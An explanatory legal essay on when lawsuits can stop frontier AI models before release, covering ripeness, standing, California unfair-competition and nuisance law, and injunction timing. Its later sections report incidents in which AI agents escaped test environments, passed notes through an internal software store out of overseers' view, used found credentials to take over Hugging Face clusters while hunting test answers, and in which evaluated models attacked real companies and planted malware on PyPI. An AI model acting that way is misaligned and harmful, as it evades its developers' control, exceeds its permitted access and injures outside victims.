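On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which had lost the tire-pressure case over its risk figures. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

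The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks) or superintelligence;
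- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. ABC News reports that they want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Claims Journal describes the same request as a bar on "further development" of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The wording could matter a great deal because companies update these products constantly and would need to know which updates count as a new model.

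The nonprofits object to the companies' practices rather than a particular release, so they don't need to know when the next model will come out. In their view, the companies are breaking the law now and will still be breaking it whenever the judge considers the case. This is a good answer to the objection that a developer may never release a given model.

The argument for ripeness is stronger for some of the five practices than for others. If the allegations are true, AI systems have already hacked outsiders' computers and escaped their developers' control. But the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also describes the companies as "rapidly approaching" the point at which AI improves itself without human help. The nonprofits seem to accept that this point is still ahead, and the companies' lawyers will surely quote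 the phrase. A judge could let the hacking claim go forward and treat the claims about superintelligence as premature, much as the Supreme Court did in 1983 with challenges to two California rules on nuclear plants.

### The incidents and the warnings

The nonprofits begin with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped supposedly protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The nonprofits add that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They cite news stories that attribute the last two incidents to Anthropic's models.

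The July incident is probably the most important fact in any of these cases. The agents were running on OpenAI's own systems when they attacked an outsider, so a model can injure somebody without being released to customers. A plaintiff who fears internal deployment can now cite an example, rather than only a theory, of how a model on the developer's computers could reach her.

None of the victims is a plaintiff. Hugging Face or the University of New Mexico could describe a specific injury, while the four nonprofit plaintiffs say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. That argument would be weak in federal court after *Clapper* and *Trump v. California*, but California courts apply their own rules on who can sue under this statute.

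A victim would have trouble too. Hugging Face could sue for damages over the July attack, but to get an injunction in federal court it would have to show that it was likely to be attacked again. And a company that depends on good relations with AI developers may not want to ask a judge to shut them down.

For the larger danger, the nonprofits rely mainly on statements by the companies and their leaders, some of which are better evidence than others. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world, but Hunt, who used the same remark, admitted that Altman was probably joking. They also quote Dario Amodei's 25% estimate, which is about AI as a whole. They cite a Google DeepMind paper that calls it plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence by 2030 and warns of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

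Anthropic's filing of 10 November with the Securities and Exchange Commission may be more useful. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. According to the nonprofits, it warned that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. But if insurers can't cover the loss, the victims probably won't be paid. The warning therefore supports the argument that damages after the event would be inadequate, which is a normal reason to ask for an injunction.

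As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no court response from the companies. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately reply.

### If one developer stops, will the others carry on?

OpenAI used this objection against Hunt, pointing out that he had not claimed it was the only company with publicly available AI systems or that its competitors had better safeguards. Hunt replied that OpenAI had an "overwhelming market position", and that stopping a major contributor to a problem is worthwhile even if others continue. He relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although nobody knew how much regulation would reduce global warming.

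The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii easily distinguished that case. Congress had specifically authorized people to challenge the agency's decisions, and the Supreme Court had said that someone with such a right doesn't have to meet all the usual requirements. Hunt had no comparable right against OpenAI.

The judge was probably right about Hunt's own claims, because employers who wanted to replace workers could use Claude or Gemini if ChatGPT disappeared from Hawaii. OpenAI's market share would make little difference. But the objection is much weaker for some other kinds of harm.

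Suppose a hospital fears that a model will escape from its developer and damage the hospital's network, and that five developers each independently have a 1% chance per year of causing such an accident. The chance of at least one accident is then about 4.9% a year. An order against one developer would lower it to about 3.9%, and the Elk Grove flood ruling requires only that an order reduce the probability of harm. If the hospital instead fears that criminals will use a model to attack it, an order against one developer may achieve almost nothing, because the criminals can switch to another capable model.

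The patient who sues over Model M has this second problem. Her best answer is that Model M can do something that no other available model can. Even if a competitor will catch up in six months, the hospital could use that time to repair its security. A judge might accept that as a useful remedy, but the patient would need evidence of both the developer's and the competitor's progress, which neither company publishes.

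The nonprofits tried to avoid the problem by suing five companies together. The order they seek would cover far more of the danger than Hunt's would have, but would leave out developers in other countries. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China, and the companies can similarly argue in court that an American freeze would let less careful developers take the lead. How much this argument matters depends on how far behind those developers are, and on whether they could keep up without American advances to learn from.

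The companies could also agree to slow down together, so that none has to stop while its competitors continue, but they may be sued for doing so. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in two states have brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX over an alleged public agreement to slow down. A court order requiring all of them to slow down would not be an agreement between competitors, which is one reason a company that sincerely wanted to slow down might not fight it very hard.

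### How the suits tried to avoid being too early

| Suit | Order sought | Answer to "nothing has happened yet" | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, May 2025 | No OpenAI products in Hawaii until it shows safety measures | The products are already on sale | Dismissed in September 2025, with leave to amend four claims |
| Florida, June 2026 | No new OpenAI models without independent guardrails (added in September) | ChatGPT has already hurt people, and OpenAI's agents have hacked outsiders | Motion pending |
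| Eight states, October 2026 | No self-improving OpenAI models unless it can ensure alignment | ChatGPT has already coached people to harm themselves or others | No ruling reported |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | No new models from five companies | The companies' present practices are unlawful, and AI agents have hacked outsiders | No ruling or response from the companies |

The later plaintiffs have a better chance than Hunt did of getting a judge to consider their arguments, though they may not get the orders they want. Past harm can show that a plaintiff has a real dispute with a developer, but the judge still has to decide whether stopping future models is a sensible remedy. That remedy suits the hacking incidents reasonably well, because more capable agents could do more damage if they escaped. It is a poor fit for ChatGPT's advice to teenagers, because a judge could order changes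 to ChatGPT instead.

Hunt, Florida and the eight states all asked for conditional orders, under which OpenAI could continue once it met some safety standard. Such an order answers the objection that a future model might turn out to be safe, because the company could prove that it is and continue. But it would also make the developer prove its model safe before anyone had proved it dangerous. That reverses the usual burden of proof, which *Clapper* left with the people who feared the harm. Legislatures often impose such rules, for instance on new drugs, but a judge may be reluctant to create one for a single company.

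The requested orders also differ in reach. Hunt's request covered only products in Hawaii, and OpenAI could have complied by blocking users there. An order to stop developing a model can't be limited to Florida, because a company trains a model once and then offers it everywhere. If a judge in Highlands County grants Florida's full request, the order will affect OpenAI's users around the world. The judge could more easily grant the parts about minors and misleading safety claims, which concern a product that Floridians already use, and decide about future models later.

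## Do state courts and nuisance law allow an earlier lawsuit?

Some plaintiffs can probably sue earlier in state court than in federal court, and attorneys general benefit most. A private plaintiff can avoid parts of the federal test for standing, but she usually has to show a loss of her own, and state judges are also reluctant to decide hypothetical questions. Nuisance law has long let judges stop a danger before it hurts anyone, though most judges want strong proof that the harm is coming.

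### What state courts require

Article III governs only federal courts. State courts get their authority from state constitutions, so each state decides for itself how real a dispute must be before its courts will hear it. In Massachusetts, the governor and the legislature can ask the state's highest court for advisory opinions, which federal courts refuse to give. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that when a statute allows a plaintiff to sue, the state constitution does not require the kind of injury that federal courts do. But Texas courts follow the federal rules closely.

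California matters most for frontier models because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there. Its ripeness test comes from *Pacific Legal Foundation v. California Coastal Com* (1982). The California Coastal Commission, which controls building along the shore, often granted permits only to owners who let the public cross their land, and it had published guidelines explaining this policy. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, and a group of owners asked the courts to strike down the guidelines as a whole. Both sides wanted a ruling, but Justice Mosk held that the challenge was not ripe.

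Mosk applied both parts of the *Abbott* test. The issue was not fit for decision because the court would have had to imagine what owners might build and what the Commission might demand in return. Waiting caused little hardship because no owner had to do anything before applying for a permit. The guidelines left the Commission free to decide case by case, so Mosk called it "sheer guesswork" to conclude that the Commission would impose illegal conditions. The plaintiffs' lawyers had weakened their case by declining the trial judge's offer to hear evidence about how the Commission was using the guidelines.

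Two owners in a companion case had reinforced a seawall after the storms of 1978, and the Commission would approve the work only if they opened their whole beach to the public. They challenged that one condition and won in the trial court. The Commission later admitted that its evidence was insufficient.

So far this is close to federal law, but Mosk also endorsed two ideas that could help someone who sues over an unreleased model. He quoted an earlier court's view that a dispute is ripe when it has "reached, but has not passed" the point at which a judge can make an intelligent and useful decision. On that view, a judge should worry about deciding too late as well as too early. He also wrote that courts should not turn away a concrete dispute if delay would leave "lingering uncertainty in the law", especially when many people want to know the answer. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar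 argument in 2003, when companies that run hotels and restaurants in national parks said they needed certainty about their legal position.

The second idea is easy to overestimate. Landowners all along the California coast wanted to know whether the guidelines were lawful, but Mosk still refused to decide the case because their dispute wasn't concrete. A suit filed on 1 January, when Model M's training has just started, would probably fail in California too.

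### The Unfair Competition Law

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which makes a business practice unlawful if it breaks almost any other law and lets a judge find a practice unfair even if no other law forbids it. Section 17203 lets a court enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. A plaintiff can argue that a developer "proposes to engage" in a practice when it announces a release, and that the legislature has therefore already allowed courts to act before the release happens.

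Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Critics complained that lawyers were suing small businesses without a client or evidence that anyone had been hurt, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. Section 17204 now requires a private plaintiff to show an "injury in fact" and to have lost money or property because of the unfair competition. A judge can still stop a practice that hasn't begun, but a private plaintiff can't ask for that without having already lost money or property because of it.

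An organization may be able to get around this by spending money before the practice begins. In 2009 the insurer Aetna adopted a policy to discourage doctors in its network from sending patients to doctors outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, thought the policy interfered with medical judgment. Its lawyer estimated that staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for members, dealing with Aetna on doctors' behalf and asking two state agencies to step in. The association sued in 2012, and two lower courts held that it had lost nothing of its own.

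Justice Evans disagreed, writing for a unanimous court in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023). The association's salaried employees would have been paid anyway, but they could have spent those hours on other work for members, so the association had lost something of economic value. Aetna objected that the association had chosen to fight the policy. Evans replied that Aetna could easily have foreseen that doctors would complain to their association and that it would respond.

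Evans repeated an earlier ruling that the loss need only be an "identifiable trifle." She also noted that Proposition 64 adopted the federal requirement of an injury but not the requirements that the injury be traceable to the defendant and that a court order be likely to remedy it. A plaintiff still has to show that the unfair practice caused the loss. But the argument that helped to defeat Hunt in federal court, that other companies would continue to offer similar AI systems, does not obviously bear on this test. The developer would have to raise it later, when the judge decided whether an injunction was worthwhile.

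The US Chamber of Commerce warned the court that a lawyer could invent a group with a suitable mission, hire one employee, wait a few weeks, switch that person to writing complaint letters, and then sue. Evans thought such a group would probably fail. An organization must have a genuine mission that predates the dispute, and it can't count money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it. A hospital association that has trained its members in computer security for years would fit this description well, but a group founded last spring to stop Model M would have a harder time.

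Evans limited the ruling to organizations and expressly declined to address individuals, so a patient can't assume that time she spends worrying or reading about Model M counts as lost property. Aetna's policy had also been in force for about three years when the association sued, so it is unclear whether a group can gain standing under section 17204 by responding to a practice that a company has only proposed. A developer could reasonably argue that the words "as a result of the unfair competition" require the unfair competition to have already occurred.

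Developers can also challenge the reasoning behind the ruling. Evans relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue over the drain on its resources. In the 2024 mifepristone case, the Court read *Havens* narrowly and said that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by opposing a defendant's actions. California's courts don't have to adopt that reading, because they are interpreting a California statute. But the voters took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, so the argument might still succeed.

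### What an attorney general doesn't have to prove

Only private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money. California's attorney general can sue under the same law without showing that anyone has. This avoids the tension between the two sections and makes the attorney general the natural plaintiff to rely on the words "proposes to engage".

Nuisance law gives public officials a similar advantage. A public nuisance is an interference with something everyone shares, such as a clean river or safe air. A private person can usually sue over one only if it has injured her differently from everyone else. In 1939 Oregon's highest court allowed commercial fishermen to sue a city and two factories whose waste killed salmon and rotted the fishermen's nets, because people who never fished had lost nothing comparable. In 2018 Arizona's highest court refused to let the Hopi Tribe sue over artificial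 snow made from wastewater on mountains the tribe holds sacred. It held that religious or emotional ties to public land do not create a special injury.

This rule is particularly bad for people who fear an AI catastrophe, because the more people a disaster would kill, the harder it is for any one of them to argue that she would suffer differently from the rest.

A state doesn't need a special injury. In 1907 the US Supreme Court ordered copper companies in Tennessee to stop sending sulfurous fumes into Georgia, although the state itself owned very little of the damaged land. Justice Holmes wrote that a state has an interest of its own in the land and air within its borders. But a state still has to prove the danger. Missouri sued over a canal that carried Chicago's sewage toward the Mississippi because it feared typhoid in St. Louis. The Court let the case go ahead in 1901, then ruled against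 Missouri in 1906 because the evidence did not show that the sewage had caused typhoid there.

| | Private plaintiff in California | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money or property (Unfair Competition Law) | Required | Not required |
| Special injury (public nuisance) | Required | Not required |
| Proof of an unlawful or unfair practice, or of a plan for one | Required | Required |
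| Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law | Unavailable | Available |

Unlike a private plaintiff, California's attorney general can also subpoena a company's documents during an investigation, before filing suit. The company can fight the subpoena in court, as the nonprofit in *First Choice* did in New Jersey. Even so, this power addresses perhaps the worst problem in suing over an unreleased model, which is that the developer has the evidence.

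None of this obliges an attorney general to sue, and a private plaintiff cannot force one to. Attorneys general answer to voters, have limited staff and may not want to drive a large employer out of the state.

### Stopping a nuisance before it starts

Long before anyone talked about ripeness, English courts let plaintiffs ask for a *quia timet* injunction (Latin for "because he fears") to prevent an injury that hadn't happened yet. The courts granted these orders cautiously. In *Fletcher v. Bealey*, a case from the 1880s, a paper maker on the River Irwell needed clean water and sued a company that was piling up chemical waste upstream. The judge required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial. He dismissed the suit because the waste might not leak into the river for years, and the company might find a way to deal with it by then, but he left the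 paper maker free to sue again if the danger increased.

American lawyers call the modern version anticipatory or prospective nuisance. Courts recognize it but disagree about how sure a judge must be that the harm will occur. Under the strictest standard, a plaintiff must show that a nuisance will "necessarily result". An Illinois appeals court used those words in 1966, when it allowed a planned dam but blocked a plan to discharge sewage into a stream that ran past the plaintiffs' land. Other judges ask whether the harm is highly probable or reasonably certain.

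If a court found a 75% chance that a factory would poison a well, the neighbors would lose under the first standard and might win under the second. But judges rarely state probabilities, and the wording of the standard may matter less than how solid the evidence looks. Either standard is much harder to meet than the federal standard for standing, which a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 200,000 once satisfied. Standing only gets a plaintiff into court, while the nuisance standard decides whether she wins. A plaintiff who moves from federal to state court to avoid the rules on standing will therefore probably need better evidence to win.

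She doesn't need all of that evidence when she files. The Illinois State Bar Association summarizes an Illinois appeals court's ruling on a prospective nuisance claim over a silica sand mine. The court threw out some allegations because they were bare conclusions, but let others proceed because they described specific activities that the company's agreement with the village allowed, including round-the-clock mining and daytime blasting. Someone suing over Model M would want similar written evidence, such as a document that sets out who will get access and what the model will be able to do.

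### The waste site at Wilsonville

The best-known American case of this kind began in the village of Wilsonville, Illinois, where SCA Services ran a 130-acre chemical dump above an abandoned coal mine, mostly inside the village limits. The company buried cyanide, arsenic, mercury and toxic industrial chemicals called PCBs, nearly all of it in steel drums. The village sued in April 1977, only a few months after the dump began taking waste, and the state attorney general also sued.

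The feared disaster had not happened. The plaintiffs' experts thought the old mine would sink, the trenches would crack and chemicals would get into the groundwater. One of them had a trench dug on a farm half a mile from the dump, where the ground had already split, and poured green dye into a crack about ten feet away. The dye reached the trench within 25 minutes. Another expert predicted fires or explosions if the buried chemicals mixed, but he couldn't give a formula for the reaction or say when it would happen or how bad it would be. The company's experts answered that any sinking would be shallow and that engineers could repair it.

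In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a company to close its dump, dig up everything it had buried and restore the land. The trial judge had issued the order after a 104-day trial. The Supreme Court agreed with the company that a feared injury must be highly probable, but found that this one was, and wrote that "[a] court does not have to wait for it to happen."

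The company had government permits, including 185 for particular deliveries of waste, but the court gave them little weight because the state had relied on the company's own inaccurate data. The federal Environmental Protection Agency also asked the court to consider other solutions and warned that digging up the drums might cause fires and explosions, but the court was not persuaded. An AI developer should therefore not expect a judge to defer to an official approval based on the developer's own test results, at least if the plaintiff can show that those results were wrong.

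*Wilsonville* is the best precedent for closing down a dangerous activity before a disaster, but the plaintiffs had several advantages that Model M's opponents would lack. The dump was already open and already a nuisance. Residents complained of dust and of smells that made their eyes burn, and trucks had spilled toxic liquid on the main street. The company didn't contest those findings on appeal, so the court could say that only the worst of the damage lay in the future. The hot water in *Duke Power* played much the same role. The judges could also rely on geology, and a court can understand the danger of a coal mine under a chemical dump from photographs. Finally, they could tell the company to put its dump somewhere else, but moving a model wouldn't make it safe.

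The village got a judgment 16 months after it sued, and the final ruling came almost three years after that. The delay was tolerable because drums rust slowly, but it could be too long where harm develops faster.

### Does a worse disaster need less proof?

The company complained that the lower courts had looked at how bad a leak would be and ignored how likely it was. The appeals court had indeed been more flexible than the Illinois Supreme Court later was. It reasoned that the harm was uncertain but would probably be catastrophic if it happened, relying on a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The comment advises judges to consider the seriousness and nearness of a threat together, and to be less willing to assume a threat is too remote when the harm would be more serious.

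Justice Ryan agreed with the Illinois Supreme Court's result but wrote separately in favor of a similar approach. According to LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc*, a case summary for law students, he thought the required probability of harm should fall as the severity of the potential harm rises. A judge could then issue an injunction against a potential catastrophe even if it was not highly probable.

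Simple arithmetic shows why this is attractive. Suppose an injunction would cost the defendant C and prevent a harm H that has probability p. The order does more good than harm if p × H is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C ÷ H. If delaying a model costs $100 million and the feared harm is $200 million, the break-even probability is 50%, which is close to requiring that the harm be likely. If the feared harm is $10 billion, the break-even probability is 1%. It rises to 2% if the order would remove only half the danger because criminals could use another model. A judge who insisted on high probability in the $10 billion case would let the defendant take risks whose expected harm to others far exceeds the cost of delay.

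Under Ryan's approach, a weak case about the end of the world might fare better than a strong case about a polluted well, because a plaintiff can always describe a bigger disaster. Johnson saw this difficulty in the collider case. A judge could partly address it by requiring good evidence for whatever probability the plaintiff claims, so that proving a 2% chance of harm would count for more than being unable to rule out a 20% chance.

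Ryan's view is not the law in Illinois, because the majority kept the requirement that harm be highly probable. His view has some support in the *Restatement* and resembles the Second Circuit's reasoning on standing in a case about mad cow disease. A plaintiff facing a serious but unlikely harm should cite it but be prepared to lose under the ordinary rule.

A judge who finds a nuisance may still refuse to shut it down. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court accepted that a cement plant was damaging its neighbors' property but let it stay open if the company paid them. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the trial judge had put the neighbors' permanent losses at $185,000. One judge dissented because he thought this amounted to selling a license to do wrong. He would have given the company 18 months to fix the problem or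 close. An AI developer would like the majority's solution, which might be fair for harm that money can repair but would be useless for harm too large for the developer to pay for.

### Is a model a nuisance or a product?

Nuisance cases have traditionally been about how people use land. Since the 1990s, states and cities have also brought them against companies that sold tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids. Courts disagree about whether this is allowed.

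In 2008 Rhode Island's Supreme Court threw out a verdict against makers of lead paint, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. Oklahoma's Supreme Court went further in 2021 when it overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. But in 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, though selling the paint would not have been enough on its own.

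The way a developer deploys a model could therefore matter a great deal:

- In a hosted release, the developer keeps control of the model, so the argument that helped the paint companies is much weaker.
- In an open-weight release, the developer gives up control, which makes the legal argument for nuisance weaker just as the danger becomes harder to reverse.
- In internal deployment, the developer hasn't sold anything. It is doing something risky on its own computers that might escape and injure outsiders, which looks more like the dump at Wilsonville than like a can of paint.

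A plaintiff who fears that a model will escape during internal deployment may have a better nuisance claim than one who fears misuse after release. She would still have to persuade a judge that breaking into computers can violate a right that the public shares. An attack that closed a city's emergency rooms might violate such a right, but an attack on one company's server probably wouldn't.

### Removal to federal court, and back again

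A plaintiff who sues in state court may not be able to stay there. The defendant can move many cases to federal court by filing a notice, a step called removal. It can do this if the plaintiff relies on federal law, or if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A defendant usually can't use the second ground when it is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Removal takes effect without a judge's permission, and the state court must stop work on the case at once.

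But a federal court can hear a removed case only if it could have heard the case originally, so the plaintiff must have standing under Article III. If she doesn't, federal law requires the judge to remand the case, which means sending it back to state court. The US Supreme Court noted in 1991 that the statute's wording gives the judge no discretion to dismiss the case instead.

A developer that removes a case from state to federal court has to show that the plaintiff's injury is real and imminent to keep it there. To get the case dismissed, the developer would like to argue the opposite, but if it succeeds, the case goes back to the state court it was trying to avoid. Hunt lost this advantage by filing his case against OpenAI in federal court. If he had filed in a Hawaii state court and OpenAI had removed the case, the same finding that he had no standing would have sent it back to judges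 who apply Hawaii's more generous rules. He might have lost there too, but a judge would have had to consider his claims.

The federal court must likewise remand an unripe claim to state court if the ripeness problem arises under Article III. If the claim is unripe only on prudential grounds, the federal court has power to hear it, so the statute doesn't require a remand and the judge might dismiss the case instead.

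A plaintiff can reduce the risk of removal to federal court by leaving out federal claims or by suing a developer in its home state. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that if she drops her federal claims after removal, a federal court with no other basis for jurisdiction must send the rest of the case back. A state attorney general's lawsuit is harder still to remove, because a state is not a citizen of any state for this purpose, so the developer can't base removal on a difference in citizenship.

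### Model M in a California court

Suppose Model M's developer is headquartered in San Francisco, and on 15 April an employee tells three people about the dangerous test result: the patient, the head of an old hospital association and a lawyer in the attorney general's office.

The patient gains the least from suing in a state court. If she pays for an identity-theft monitoring service, she can argue that the developer forced the expense on her, and no rule like the one in *Trump v. California* automatically stops her. But a California judge could easily find that she chose to buy the service, and *Aetna* doesn't settle the matter because it covers only organizations. Thousands of other patients have records on the same servers, which weakens her nuisance claim because her injury doesn't look special.

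The hospital association's staff can immediately start warning members, checking which systems are vulnerable and writing to state officials. Those hours probably count as a loss of property under *Aetna* as long as they aren't spent preparing for a lawsuit. If the developer starts using the model internally on 1 May, the association can argue that the risky practice has begun. To stop the release as well, it needs evidence that the developer is proposing to release the model, which it may not have until the announcement on 1 June. If nobody had tipped it off in April, it would have 14 days to learn about the model, spend staff time responding and file suit. The California Medical Association took about two years to complete the same steps.

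The attorney general doesn't have to show a loss or wait for the announcement. A subpoena in late April could turn up the test results, the plans for internal use and any release date the developer has picked. She would still need to identify a law that the release would break, argue convincingly that the release would be unfair, or prove that a nuisance was highly probable. A developer with good safeguards might defeat all three arguments. But if an internal calendar shows a 15 June release, she could file in early May, several weeks before the public hears that Model M exists.

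## When does a lawsuit come too late?

Even an attorney general who sues over Model M in early May may be too late to prevent some of the harm, because a model can damage other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. A federal case that goes to trial will also usually outlast the model it is about, so the plaintiff needs an emergency order, and she may have to show that the case still matters once the model is released.

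### What a release makes permanent

A developer can't recall open weights after releasing them, but it can cut off one or all customers of a hosted model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic disrupted each operation, which it couldn't have done if they had been running the model on their own machines.

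Developers can also stop internal use quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI could therefore comply with a court order to pause a model without technical difficulty.

Switching a model off doesn't undo what people have already done with it. A criminal who used a hosted model to write an attack program keeps the program. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early paper on how governments might oversee frontier models, gives three reasons these models are hard to regulate. One is that it is difficult to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

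### Harm before release

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, and on 26 May one of them used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know that agents had used the store as a message board.

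OpenAI rebuilt the software store and resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents were online again. On 10 July one of them shared 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet, and by 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters. They were looking for answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. OpenAI (2026) later updated that statement to say it had deactivated and encrypted the research model.

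A lawsuit to stop the model's release would have achieved nothing, because OpenAI wasn't going to release it. Some OpenAI staff had about six weeks' warning, from the first unplanned internet access to the attack, but outsiders had none.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases it found in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets, and the instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

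- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
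- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, about seven months before Anthropic found out.

An organization can't sue over an attack it doesn't know about. When Anthropic announced the first three cases on 30 July, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The developer's first account may also change. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. A victim who sued in early August would have had weaker evidence.

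All four incidents happened during Anthropic's regular pre-release tests, and the models ran without the safeguards of the public versions. Plaintiffs often ask a judge to block a release until the developer has done more testing, but in these cases the testing caused the harm. Such an order would not have protected the victims unless it also required the developer to isolate its tests properly.

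### Court time and release time

Hunt's suit against OpenAI was a short case by federal standards. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii recorded, OpenAI asked for a dismissal 42 days after he filed, and the judge granted it without a hearing. In the 134 days between his filing in May 2025 and the dismissal, OpenAI released:

- Codex, a coding agent, on 16 May;
- o3-pro, a model for difficult reasoning problems, on 10 June;
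- ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, on 17 July;
- gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models, on 5 August;
- GPT-5, its new flagship, on 7 August;
- GPT-5-Codex on 15 September, two days before the dismissal.

Even if Hunt had won everything he asked for on 17 September, no order could have recalled the two open-weight models.

OpenAI kept up a similar pace in 2026. In February, its latest coding model was GPT-5.3-Codex, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a complaint about that release. On 21 July, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's latest public model. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

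After 134 days, Hunt's case had settled only whether he could sue. In recent years, federal civil cases that reached trial took a median of nearly three years to get there. Someone who sued over GPT-4 Turbo when OpenAI announced it in November 2023 could have expected a trial around the end of 2026.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI halts a research job after deciding to | 35 seconds |
| Mythos 5's malicious package stays online | About 1 hour |
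| OpenAI's agents go from exposed credentials to control of Hugging Face clusters | 2 days |
| Model M goes from announcement to release | 14 days |
| Hunt's suit goes from filing to dismissal | 134 days |
| The collider suit goes from filing to the end of the appeal | 29 months |
| The median federal civil trial begins after filing | Close to 3 years |

### Getting an order in time

A preliminary injunction is the only remedy that a plaintiff can realistically get before a release and that lasts until the court decides the case. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order faster, sometimes within hours and without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days and the judge can usually extend it only once.

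The test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

- she is likely to win the case;
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favors her;
- the order would serve the public interest.

*Winter* was about the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off Southern California. Environmental groups said the sound injured whales and other marine mammals, and the Navy should have studied the effects first. The Navy told the U.S. Supreme Court that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented injury from sonar. The lower courts had allowed the exercises only with precautions, because the groups had shown a "possibility" of irreparable injury. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Supreme Court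 found that standard too lenient. It required that injury be *likely*, and added that other interests would have outweighed even a likely injury.

A plaintiff who seeks an order against a frontier model must show that the harm they fear is both irreparable and likely. An open-weight release makes almost any harm that follows irreparable, but it doesn't prove that the harm will happen. The evidence that it will is weakest before the release, when an order would be most useful.

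The probability that matters is the chance of harm before the court decides the case, which could take three years. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, the chance over three years is:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

If "likely" means more than 50%, the yearly chance would have to be about 21%. Judges don't calculate it this way, and the Supreme Court hasn't defined "likely" as a percentage. But the arithmetic shows how a plaintiff could face more than enough risk for standing and still fall far short of the risk needed for an injunction.

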